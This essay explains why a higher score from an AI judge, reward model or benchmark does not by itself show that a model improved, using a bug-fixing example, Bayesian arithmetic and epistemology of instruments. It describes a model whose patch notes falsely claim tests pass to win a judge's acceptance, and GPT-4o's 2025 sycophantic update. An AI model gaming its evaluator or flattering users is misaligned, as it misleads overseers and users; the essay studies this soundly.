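# Checking whether an evaluator is correct before concluding that a model has improved

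## Models, evaluators and what a score is meant to show

In machine learning, an *evaluator* is anything that turns a model's outputs into a score or a preference. The model is often a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The evaluator may be a set of exam questions with stored answers, a suite of software tests, a second language model or a person. When a developer announces that a new model beats an older one at mathematics or programming, the evidence is nearly always a higher score from some evaluator. *Validation* means gathering evidence that such scores support the conclusion someone draws from them.

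Comparing models this way became standard practice through DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded AI research through years of large promises and had trouble telling whether any had been fulfilled. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the agency began in the late 1980s to support work on concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for scoring them. They treat the benchmarks that grew out of this as measuring instruments, much like psychological tests, where the model is the test taker and people draw further conclusions from its score.

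Suppose a company has two versions, A and B, of a model that fixes software bugs. It runs both on the same 200 bug reports, each supplied with the relevant code. For each report, the model returns a patch (a change to the code) and a short note explaining it. A second language model, the judge, reads the report, patch and note, and returns either "accept" or "reject". It accepts 110 of A's patches and 130 of B's, so A scores 55% and B scores 65%. The company wants to conclude that B is better at fixing bugs.

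### The kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a benchmark with an *answer key*, a fixed list of questions stored with their correct answers. It takes the model's output and the stored answer and returns right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses the sum of all primes below 20 as an example. The model can reason at any length as long as its final answer is inside an agreed marker. A line of code then extracts the marker's contents and compares them with 77.

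This doesn't work for programs, since two correct programs can look quite different. Automatic tests instead run the model's code and check what it does. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The result is pass or fail, or sometimes the share of tests that passed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a common arrangement for bug fixing in which a patch counts only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. These checks are fast, cheap and repeatable. Their main weakness is that they can reject a valid answer whose form nobody foresaw.

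An *AI judge* is a language model with instructions to grade. It takes in the task and one or two outputs, often with a reference answer or a *rubric* (a list of criteria), and gives out a grade or a verdict on which output is better. Lambert reproduces one influential set of instructions. They tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and so on, to disregard the length of the answers and the order in which they appear, and to finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. (Telling a judge to disregard length is of course no guarantee that length has no effect.)

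A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Unlike a judge, it has no written criteria. People mark which of two responses they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The patterns that distinguish preferred responses from the others in that data become its criteria, including patterns that the people who marked them would reject as criteria.

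Human raters review the material the organisers give them and return a rating, a ranking or a choice between two outputs. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) says they provide high-fidelity signals on qualities like coherence and helpfulness, but lists cost, slowness and disagreement between raters as drawbacks. Developers therefore often use an automatic evaluator for most of the work and have people audit a sample. But human raters are evaluators too, and one in a hurry can approve a useless patch because the note beside it is well written.

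What the evaluator is given to judge matters a lot. Anthropic separates the *transcript* of an attempt, everything the model wrote and did, from its *outcome*, the state of the world afterwards. If a booking assistant writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the bug-fixing case, the judge gets the patch and the note but never runs the code, so it has to infer the outcome from text that B partly wrote.

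### Training with a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. They then train it on example questions with good answers, which teaches it to respond in the right format. After that, they usually adjust it with a reward. The model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

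*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the aim of this last stage as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\;o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $q$ for a question drawn from a collection $D$, $o$ for an output that the model $\pi_\theta$ generates in reply, and $r(o)$ for the reward. So training looks for the parameters that make the average reward as high as possible. In the family of methods Lambert describes, each step changes the parameters roughly in proportion to

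$$\Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes output $o$ more likely. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the output was, typically as its reward minus the average reward of comparable outputs.

Suppose the company trains its model with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The model generates four patches for one bug report, and the judge accepts two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5, so $\Psi$ is +0.5 for each accepted patch and −0.5 for each rejected one. Suppose also that one of the accepted patches doesn't fix the bug, and the judge accepted it because of a confident note. Its $\Psi$ is still +0.5, the same as for the real fix. Nothing else in the update depends on whether the bug is fixed, so the step favours the failed patch and its note as strongly as the working patch.

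Any of the evaluators above can in principle supply $r$. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* it is a reward model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* it is an answer key or a set of tests. Developers also use AI judges, with or without rubrics. This is possible because measuring and training need the same kind of device, one that takes in an output and gives out a number. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, makes this point about reward models and the automatic metrics that researchers use to compare systems. They do the same job, he argues, though the people who build them rarely read each other's papers. OpenAI's *Graders*, a page of developer documentation, shows how literal the overlap can be: a customer could write one grader, returning a number from 0 to 1, and use it either to test a model or to fine-tune it. (OpenAI is now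 retiring the feature.)

The two uses put different demands on the device, however. A score that someone reads off at the end leaves the model as it was, whereas a reward pulls the model towards whatever earns it, flaws in the evaluator included. Gehrmann accordingly wants the two fields to share methods but warns against letting a reward model replace a metric or the reverse, on the grounds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. (Training far enough against a reward model can stall or lower the quality it stands for, which goes by the name *overoptimization*.)

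### Measured gain and true gain

Write $S(m)$ for the score of model $m$. With $n$ tasks $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is usually just an average,

$$S(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,m(x_i)),$$

where $s$ is what the evaluator gives out for a single output. In the bug-fixing case $s$ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If the evaluator compares outputs in pairs instead, $S(m)$ can be the share of comparisons that $m$ wins.

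The *target quality* $V(m)$ is the property the company cares about, which here is the share of bug reports for which the patch removes the fault and breaks nothing else. B improves on A if $V(B)>V(A)$. The *measured gain* is $S(B)-S(A)$ and the *true gain* is $V(B)-V(A)$.

The company knows $S$ for both versions but not $V$. To find $V$, it would need another procedure, such as having engineers reproduce each fault and check whether the patch fixes it. In an invented case, we can stipulate $V$.

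| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that fix the bug | 100 | 100 |
| Judge accepts, among these | 90 | 90 |
| Patches that don't fix the bug | 100 | 100 |
| Judge accepts, among these | 20 | 40 |
| Total accepted | 110 (55%) | 130 (65%) |

Both versions fix half the bugs, so the true gain is zero, but the measured gain is 10 percentage points. The whole difference comes from patches that don't work. B's notes are more confident about the root cause and include a claim that the tests now pass, and the judge accepts twice as many of B's failed patches. This could easily happen if B was trained against this judge, but any change that made the notes more persuasive would have the same effect.

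The judge need not be especially bad, either. It gives the right verdict on 170 of A's 200 patches and on 150 of B's, which many people would find acceptable if they saw only the overall rate. Its *sensitivity*, the share of good patches it passes, is the same for both versions, but its *specificity*, the share of bad patches it fails, differs. B could even score higher than A while fixing fewer bugs. If B fixed only 90 bugs and the judge behaved at the same rates, it would accept 81 of the working patches and 44 of the 110 others, 125 in all. B would then score 62.5%, up 7.5 points on A, although its true fix rate would be 5 points lower. The judge's errors can also make a version that fixes more bugs but writes curt notes score lower.

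$S$ and $V$ are easy to compare here because both are shares of the same 200 tasks, but often they have no common unit. If a reward model's average output rises from 1.2 to 1.9, that may be decent evidence that quality went up, but it doesn't show how many more bugs were fixed. Claiming that B is better by a specific amount therefore requires more from the evaluator than claiming only that B is better.

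$V$ also needs a precise definition, because "good at fixing bugs" is ambiguous. Anthropic points out that a model with a 75% chance of success per attempt has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is above 98%. A team that reviews several candidate patches and keeps the best one cares about something close to the chance of at least one success, while a team that applies patches unattended cares about the chance of succeeding every time. A score that is a good guide to one of these can be a poor guide to the other.

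### Three questions about a score

People often confuse three questions about a figure like B's 65%: whether the calculation is correct, whether repeating the evaluation would give a similar figure, and whether the figure tracks $V$.

Computing a score correctly means that the software did what the scoring rule prescribes. Scoring code has to do something when a grader crashes or returns gibberish, and the usual choice is to record a zero. OpenAI's graders, for example, give a 0 when a custom scoring program throws an error or when a judge's reply contains no number. In the average, such a zero is indistinguishable from a wrong answer. If the company's script had lost ten of the judge's acceptances of A's patches and counted them as rejections, half of the 10-point gap would come from that error. Lambert warns about a slightly different case, in which scores plummet because a model writes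 its answers in a format that the scoring code doesn't expect. There the code may have followed its rule exactly, but the rule is a poor way to measure whether the model knew the answer.

*Reliability* concerns whether the figure would recur. The same model can produce a different patch on a second run, the same judge can return a different verdict on the same patch, and another 200 bug reports would be easier or harder. Some of this variation is simple to estimate. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 5 points for the gap between 55% and 65% on 200 tasks. The measured gain is roughly twice that, which is suggestive but not conclusive. (Both versions worked on the same reports, which probably makes the real uncertainty somewhat smaller.) Running several attempts per task and collecting more tasks both reduce the uncertainty. Lambert also mentions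 the common practice of setting the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its verdicts but makes any bias toward confident notes more consistent.

Suppose the company corrects the script and uses 20,000 bug reports instead of 200. The standard error shrinks to about half a point, and the 10-point gain is still there. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the observed score is a good estimate of the score the model would get on new cases from the same population if the test data are independent of the models, drawn at random from that population and numerous enough. But both scores come from the same evaluator. More data brings $S(m)$ closer to its own long-run average, which is not $V(m)$ unless the judge's errors happen to cancel.

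The remaining question is *validity*, or whether the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. The company has a correct and highly repeatable measurement of how often its judge accepts B's patches, but B fixes no more bugs than A. To discover this, the company would have to check whether the bug is actually gone for at least some of the patches. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't reveal it.

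## The argument that a progress claim needs a validated evaluator

The bug-fixing company could find out whether version B is really better by having engineers reproduce the faults and try the patches. That costs money, and the company already has the judge's verdicts. The argument for doing it anyway goes as follows:

1. Whether B improves on A is a fact about the target quality $V$. B is better if it fixes more bugs, whatever score it gets.
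2. What the company has observed is a difference in the score $S$.
3. That difference supports a true gain only so far as it is likelier when there is a true gain than when there is none.
4. How likely it is in each case depends on the evaluator, and in particular on what earns a high score besides fixing bugs.
5. The score alone doesn't settle these likelihoods, so anyone who relies on them needs other grounds for them.

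People draw two conclusions from this. The strong one is that nobody is entitled to claim that B is better until someone has validated the evaluator. The moderate one is that we should be only as confident in the claim as our reasons for trusting the evaluator justify. It's easy to argue for the moderate conclusion and then write as if you had established the strong one.

Freiesleben and Zezulka put a similar argument in the form $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of additional assumptions and $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw. They ask researchers to state $I$, list the assumptions that would make it follow, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow $I$ to what the evidence supports. They argue that an inference is only as strong as the support for its assumptions, so one bad assumption can undermine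 it even if the others hold. This leads to the moderate conclusion that a weakly supported assumption calls for a more modest claim, but not necessarily for making no claim.

The argument does not apply to claims about $S$ alone, such as "B scores ten points higher with this judge", which need only a correct calculation. Someone could also define a good patch as one the judge accepts, which would make $S$ and $V$ the same, but that definition is no use to a customer with a broken program.

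### From a measured gain to a degree of belief

Suppose the company starts with even odds that B is better, and then sees B score at least three points higher than A. Call this result $E$. Suppose also that $E$ has a chance of 0.8 if B is better and 0.2 if it isn't, since a lucky draw of tasks can produce a gain too. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{better}\mid E)=\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.80.$$

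Only the ratio of the two chances matters here. It is 4 to 1, so even odds become odds of 4 to 1.

Now suppose that the judge favours long answers and that B writes longer ones. B may then gain three points without fixing any more bugs, so the second chance rises, say to 0.7. (The first would probably rise a little too, but leaving it at 0.8 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The same calculation gives 0.8/1.5, or 0.53, so the same three-point gain gives the company almost no evidence that B fixes more bugs.

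The company may not know which kind of judge it has. If it considers both kinds equally likely, the chance of $E$ when B isn't better is the average of 0.2 and 0.7, which is 0.45, and the probability that B is better rises to 0.64. This is slightly less than the midpoint between 0.80 and 0.53 because the gain is also evidence about the judge. A judge that favours length produces such gains more often, so the probability that the company has one rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

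More generally, if $w$ is the probability the company gave beforehand to the judge having no preference for length, then

$$P(\text{better}\mid E)=\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2w+0.7(1-w)}.$$

This is the cap mentioned in the moderate conclusion. At $w=0.9$, the company can be 76% confident that B is better. With this result, its confidence can't exceed 80% even at $w=1$.

Testing the judge would raise the company's confidence in B to roughly 0.80 if the judge turned out fine and lower it to roughly 0.53 if it didn't. Weighted by the current probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, these average out to 0.64, its current confidence. So the company can't expect validation to make it more confident in B, but it can expect to learn whether the judge works, which matters if it would ship B at 0.80 and not at 0.53.

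Repeating the comparison is a poor substitute for validating the judge. If the judge has no length bias, a second three-point gain on fresh tasks would raise the probability that B is better from 0.80 to 0.94. A judge biased towards length would still score B's answers higher on the fresh tasks because they are still longer, so the second gain would mostly reflect whatever caused the first.

Philosophers of science have studied this kind of uncertainty for laboratory instruments. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) model an instrument that is either perfectly accurate or no better than a randomiser, where the scientist doesn't know which. In their simplest example, the hypothesis has a 1/2 probability of being true and the instrument has a 1/2 probability of being accurate. A favourable report then raises the probability of the hypothesis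 only to 5/8, whereas their formula would give 3/4 if the instrument were known to be perfectly accurate.

Another example starts with a hypothesis that has a 0.1 probability of being true and an instrument that has a 0.26 probability of being accurate. After a favourable report, the probability of the hypothesis rises to about 0.16, but the probability that the instrument is accurate drops to about 0.07. A surprising result can therefore lower confidence in the instrument more than it raises confidence in the hypothesis. If a small change to a prompt appears to raise a model's fix rate by 30 points, it is sensible to check the scoring script first.

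*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that a bad instrument's output is irrelevant both in Bovens and Hartmann's model, which treats the instrument as random, and in a rival model by Claveau, which treats it as having a fixed bias. The judge that favours length is not quite like these instruments, because its verdicts carry some information about bugs, though much less than the company thinks.

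*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven AI judges in four domains, using small edits that either preserved the quality being judged or changed it. Human annotators had established the direction of each change. Judges that passed a stability threshold scored an average of 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the quality stayed the same, but 0.319 for changing it when the quality changed. The paper also tested rules based only on the surface form of two answers, which reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, one of them made up of human votes. These results do not establish the figure of 0.7, which depends on how much two particular models differ on the surface, but they make it hard to assume without checking that a judge responds to quality rather than surface form.

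### Knowledge from an unchecked instrument

Some philosophers would deny that the company needs separate grounds for trusting the judge. *Reliabilism*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes it, emphasises whether the process behind a belief tends to lead to truth. ("Reliable" here means mostly right, not merely repeatable.) On a simple version, if the judge is in fact a good guide to which model fixes more bugs, the company is justified in believing its verdict that B is better, even if the company never checked the judge. Similarly, a child can know by looking that there is a cat in the room without having studied eyesight. Durán (2025) defends a reliabilism for algorithms, on which their outputs can be justified without making the algorithm transparent.

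The standard objection is a story by Jonathan Vogel, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out step by step. Roxanne's car has a reliable gas gauge. She has no information about whether it works, but she believes what it shows. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She does the same on many other days, without ever looking in the tank, and infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Each belief came from a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that she now knows the gauge is reliable.

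The company could do the same with its judge. When the judge accepts a patch, the company takes that as showing that the patch works, and so records the verdict as correct. After 200 patches the judge has a perfect score. Asking the judge to double-check its own verdicts is close to this procedure, which nobody would report as validation.

Stewart Cohen generalised the problem in 2002 and called it *easy knowledge*. He argued that any theory that lets you gain knowledge from a source before you know the source is reliable makes its reliability too easy to establish, because you can build up its track record using what you learned from it. Requiring that you first know the source is reliable would avoid this, but it leads to scepticism about everything. You would need a second source to learn that the first is reliable, a third to learn that the second is, and so on until you ran out of sources.

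The strong conclusion applies this same fix to evaluators, but it need not lead to the same scepticism. The argument from running out of sources applies to perception, memory and reasoning, which William Alston argued we can't show to be reliable without using them. Engineers can test an AI judge's verdicts without relying on the judge, by running the code and seeing whether it crashes. Someone could therefore insist on checking judges first and still trust their own eyes without such a check. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, attributes a similar position to Crispin Wright, on which we are entitled to trust perception without evidence but Roxanne would need evidence about her gauge.

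Reliabilists have several replies. Alston accepted that a circular argument can justify belief in a source if the source is reliable, but added that this holds equally for crystal balls, so it doesn't help anyone pick out the good sources. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge*, keeps the idea that some knowledge comes before knowledge of reliability and questions whether Cohen's case is possible. He and James Pryor have also suggested that a circular argument's only fault is that it can't persuade a doubter. That explains a good deal, but Roxanne's case involves no doubter and something still seems wrong with it. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to block the attack on reliabilism.

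Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She knows before starting that it will never give her reason to think the gauge is bad, and that, if reliabilism is right, it will give her reason to think the gauge is good if it is good. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to recount his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king will hear much the same stories either way, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 in the earlier calculation and can't settle the question. Checking the tank with a dipstick could give Roxanne reason to think the gauge is bad, because the dipstick could come out dry when the gauge reads "full".

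This gives a simple test for any proposed validation: could the result have counted against the evaluator? It also gives a reply to *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), which holds that using one language model to judge another is circular in a way that no improvement or calibration can remove. If the only check on the judge is the opinion of a similar model, this is a serious worry. But suppose the engineers run 300 patches and compare the results with the judge's verdicts. The judge could do badly, and if it does well, the evidence for it comes from the behaviour of the programs. Bovens and Hartmann describe the same kind of check in archaeology, where researchers try a dating technique on artefacts that have their dates chiselled into them. (Where no such outcome is available, evaluators run into what sociologists of science call the experimenters' regress.)

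Part of the reliabilist objection still stands. If the company's judge is good, the company may well know that B is better without having checked the judge. This is awkward for the strong conclusion but less of a problem for the moderate one.

A judge can be mostly right about single patches and still be useless for comparing models, like the one that gave B a ten-point gain when B had not improved. To conclude that B is better, we need a reliable process for getting from the two scores to that belief. Philosophers call the difficulty of saying which process counts the *generality problem*, and here the choice of process determines whether the judge counts as reliable.

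Reliabilists usually also require that the believer have no *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the belief or its source. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* states a version with this requirement. A company arguably has a defeater if it has read that AI judges often respond to surface form and knows that its new model writes longer answers. It then needs evidence about its own judge even by reliabilist standards.

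A progress claim is normally addressed to other people, who have to decide whether to act on it. Telling them that they would have knowledge if the judge were good doesn't help them find out whether it is. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that if reliabilism for algorithms is to guide action, a responsible assessment of reliability has to rest on justification that the person concerned possesses, which typically requires an institutional division of labour. A customer can rely on an auditor's test of the judge without repeating it, but somebody has to have done the test. According to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), however, people rarely measure a judge's reliability systematically or report it next to the benchmark results.

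### Errors that cancel

A more practical objection is that comparisons don't need an accurate evaluator. If a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy, it still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. Write the score of a model as $S(m)=V(m)+b(m)$, where $b(m)$ is the evaluator's average error on that model's outputs. Then

$$S(B)-S(A)=V(B)-V(A)+[\,b(B)-b(A)\,].$$

If the error is the same for both models, the bracket is zero and the measured gain equals the true gain. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 12 of each model's 200 patches and makes no other mistakes. Both scores are then six percentage points too low, but the difference between them is correct.

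This is a good objection, and it shows that the company may only need to know whether $b(A)$ and $b(B)$ are about equal, not how accurate its judge is overall. The judge's preference for longer notes is harmless if the two versions write notes of the same length, but not if B's notes are twice as long. The company therefore needs to look for a difference between the models that affects the score without affecting the number of fixed bugs.

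Sometimes there is good reason to think no such difference exists. If B is the same model with a faster search through the codebase, and its notes look just like A's, the judge's errors on the two may well cancel. If the company trained B against this judge, they probably won't, because training favours whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. The company can also run a fairly easy check by removing the notes and having the judge score the patches again. If the gain disappears, the notes accounted for much of it. If the gain remains, the notes don't explain it, though the judge's errors may still be unequal because the patches themselves may differ in style.

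Image recognition offers some evidence for the objection. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000, and researchers long used scores on it to measure progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Recht and colleagues collected a new set of photographs using the original method and found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but kept their ranking. Researchers found similarly stable rankings on other image collections, and Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using such a benchmark to track engineering progress.

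The sizes of the gains were less stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet pictures plausibly deserve more than one label. When researchers rescored the models using several expert-supplied labels per picture, the gains between models shrank. So the original labels were more reliable for judging which of two models was better than for measuring how much better it was.

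Researchers checked that the rankings were sound by building new test sets and relabelling old images, which could have shown the rankings to be wrong. This validated the comparison between models rather than their absolute scores. The result doesn't obviously carry over to AI judges. A program scores an image classifier by comparing its labels with a stored list, so a confident explanation can't affect the score, as it might with an AI judge.

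### Use and revenue

Perhaps this argument puts too much weight on evaluators. One might say that if people keep paying for a model, it must be useful to them, and if they switch to the new version, that version must be better, so nobody needs a validated benchmark to see the improvement.

Real use is a good test of some qualities. An engineer who installs a patch usually finds out soon whether the program still crashes. If model B's patches fail more often than model A's, customers with a choice will go back to A. Real use also covers tasks that no benchmark designer thought of, and people are more careful with their own money and programs than with an anonymous survey. A company with years of such experience has reason to be confident in its models even if it has never run a formal validation.

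A rise in sales, like a rise in a score, is evidence that a model improved only to the extent that the rise is more likely if the model improved than if it didn't. Revenue can also go up because of a lower price, a better sales team or a deal that puts the model on every office computer. A controlled comparison, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, removes most of these explanations. But it measures what users choose or approve of, so the users become the evaluator, and their preferences can differ from the target quality just as anyone else's can.

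For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT‑4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the new version generally did well on stored test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response, completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

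The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. If so, the approval that counted as evidence for the update was partly caused by the fault. ChatGPT had many users at the time, 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Real-world use did help reveal the problem. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update after two days of monitoring use and feedback, along with internal signals, and it says that such use helps it find subtle problems like this one. The earlier trial relied on aggregate measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, none of which tracked flattery in enough detail. Users may object to a product that flatters them even if they liked the individual answers.

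Usage is therefore good evidence about qualities that users can recognise fairly soon and have a reason to care about. It is weaker evidence about a wrong medical answer that the user can't check, or a patch that stops a crash but opens a security hole nobody finds until a year later. It may be no evidence about harm to people who aren't customers. Sales and controlled trials may be enough to validate a claim that B is more convenient, but a claim that B is more truthful or safer also needs separate evidence that users' choices track truth or safety.

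### The conclusion that survives

The moderate conclusion holds up, with two refinements. The company needs reasons to think that this evaluator wouldn't have shown this gain unless the model had really improved, and these can be easier to find than a full account of the evaluator's accuracy. The reasons can come, for example, from a formal study, earlier experience with similar models, or evidence from use.

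The strong conclusion fails as an account of evidence. If a company gives its judge even odds of being correct, its confidence that the model has improved still rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and it would be odd to call that no evidence. There is also no natural point at which an evaluator becomes "validated", since checking 50 patches gives some support and checking 500 gives more. A regulator or a journal could still adopt the strong conclusion as a rule and refuse to consider claims without a study of the evaluator. This might be wise where developers choose their own evaluators and a false claim would do a lot of damage. But the reasons for the rule would be about incentives and the harm from mistakes, which are not part of the five steps.

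Even the moderate conclusion can be quite demanding. Suppose the company wants to be 90% sure that B is better before it says so. If the chance of seeing the observed gain is still 0.8 when B is better, the chance of seeing it when B isn't better has to be below about 0.09. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck, and might lower that second chance from 0.2 to 0.02 for a good judge. For a judge that favours length, it stays at roughly 0.7, because B's answers are still longer. If the company gives even odds that its judge is good, the extra tasks would raise its belief that B is better only from 0.64 to 0.69. To reach 0.90 with those tasks, it would need to be about 90% sure beforehand that its judge doesn't favour length.

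## How evaluator error changes a measured gain

A company that wants to be 90% sure of its claim needs to know how its judge errs. Usually it knows only how often the judge agrees with human raters, such as 85% of the time on some sample. People easily mistake this rate for *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are right. The two are sure to be equal only if all the human labels are correct, and a rater who only reads a patch can be misled by the same confident note as the judge. Agreement with people is also different from reliability, which for a judge mostly means agreement with itself. A judge that accepts every patch is perfectly reliable, and it agrees with the raters 80% of the time if they accept 80% of the patches.

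### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the raters accept 80% of a set of patches and the judge also accepts 80%. If the judge picked its 80% at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the patches and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% of the patches although the judge had read none of them. *Cohen's kappa*, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

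Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. With 85% observed agreement and 68% chance agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. If the judge and the raters had each accepted only half the patches, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

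In the 80% case, with 1,000 patches, the judge and the raters both accept 725 and both reject 125. They disagree on the other 150, of which the judge accepts 75 and the raters accept 75. The judge therefore accepts 725 of the 800 patches that the raters accept (91%), but rejects only 125 of the 200 that they reject (62.5%). The second rate matters most to a company worried about bad patches getting through, and the overall agreement rate of 85% doesn't show it.

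In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 models from nine providers as judges on three benchmarks. The 118 runs, in March and April 2026, produced about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons in which experts preferred one chatbot answer or declared a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items where one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

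On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was smaller on JudgeBench (about 24 points) and RewardBench (about 10).

Norman and colleagues put the gap down to chance agreement, but I̶t̶ that can't be the whole explanation.

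They take chance agreement on MT-Bench to be about one third, since there are three possible labels, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. But the 85% figure excludes pairs that the experts called a tie, and kappa appears to include them. Suppose a fifth of the expert labels are ties and the rest are split evenly between the two answers. A judge that never calls a tie but gets 85% of the other pairs right would agree with the experts on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement would be 40%, so kappa would be 0.47, which is within the range the audit found. Much of the gap may therefore come from how the judges handle ties. Mishandling ties is still a serious fault in a judge that compares models, because it will name winners among answers that people consider equal.

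Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label never varies and every judge gets a kappa of zero. When the auditors randomised the order, the judges' kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90. A judge's kappa on one set of items therefore may not hold on another.

The judges' rankings didn't carry over well between benchmarks either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and more than half of the judges moved at least four places. (The paper's abstract gives 14 places as the largest shift, but its table of ranks gives 15.) This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences decide the order. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge that is good at predicting which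 answer people will like can still be bad at finding the mistake in a proof.

### Consistent but biased judges

To measure reliability, the auditors gave most of the judges the same items three to five times, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on MT-Bench. But swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs, and its position-bias score of 0.192 was the highest of all 21 judges. A judge unaffected by order would score zero. On JudgeBench, swapping changed 37% of its verdicts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position-bias score of 0.125.

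This isn't a paradox, although Norman and colleagues call it one. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself every time. Reliability is worth measuring because a judge that contradicts itself can't be right both times, but high reliability rules out only that problem.

An evaluator's error also depends on its settings. The audit set the sampling temperature to zero. In earlier studies that the auditors cite, judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that temperature, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low agreement between repeated ratings from the same judge with the same prompt. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges came closest to human scores on a scale from 0 to 5 and did worst on a scale from 0 to 10, even where human raters and judges were each quite consistent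 among themselves.

If the company shows every pair in both orders, a judge's preference for one position helps each model equally often, so it adds errors to the comparison but doesn't favour either model. A preference for long answers could favour one. The audit found little sign of this, since the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But the auditors used only one set of instructions, and they warn against concluding that the length problem is solved.

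### What errors do to a gain

Let $p$ be a model's true pass rate, the share of its outputs that are good. The judge passes a share $Se$ of the good outputs (its sensitivity) and fails a share $Sp$ of the bad ones (its specificity), so it wrongly passes $1-Sp$ of the bad ones. The pass rate that the company observes is

$$q=p\,Se+(1-p)(1-Sp).$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$q=(Se+Sp-1)\,p+(1-Sp).$$

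If the judge has the same $Se$ and $Sp$ for models A and B, the last term drops out of the difference:

$$q_B-q_A=(Se+Sp-1)(p_B-p_A).$$

The factor $Se+Sp-1$ is known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. A judge with $Se=0.9$ and $Sp=0.8$ has $J=0.7$. If the true pass rate rises from 50% to 55%, the observed rate rises from 55.0% to 58.5%, so a true gain of 5 points appears as a gain of 3.5 points.

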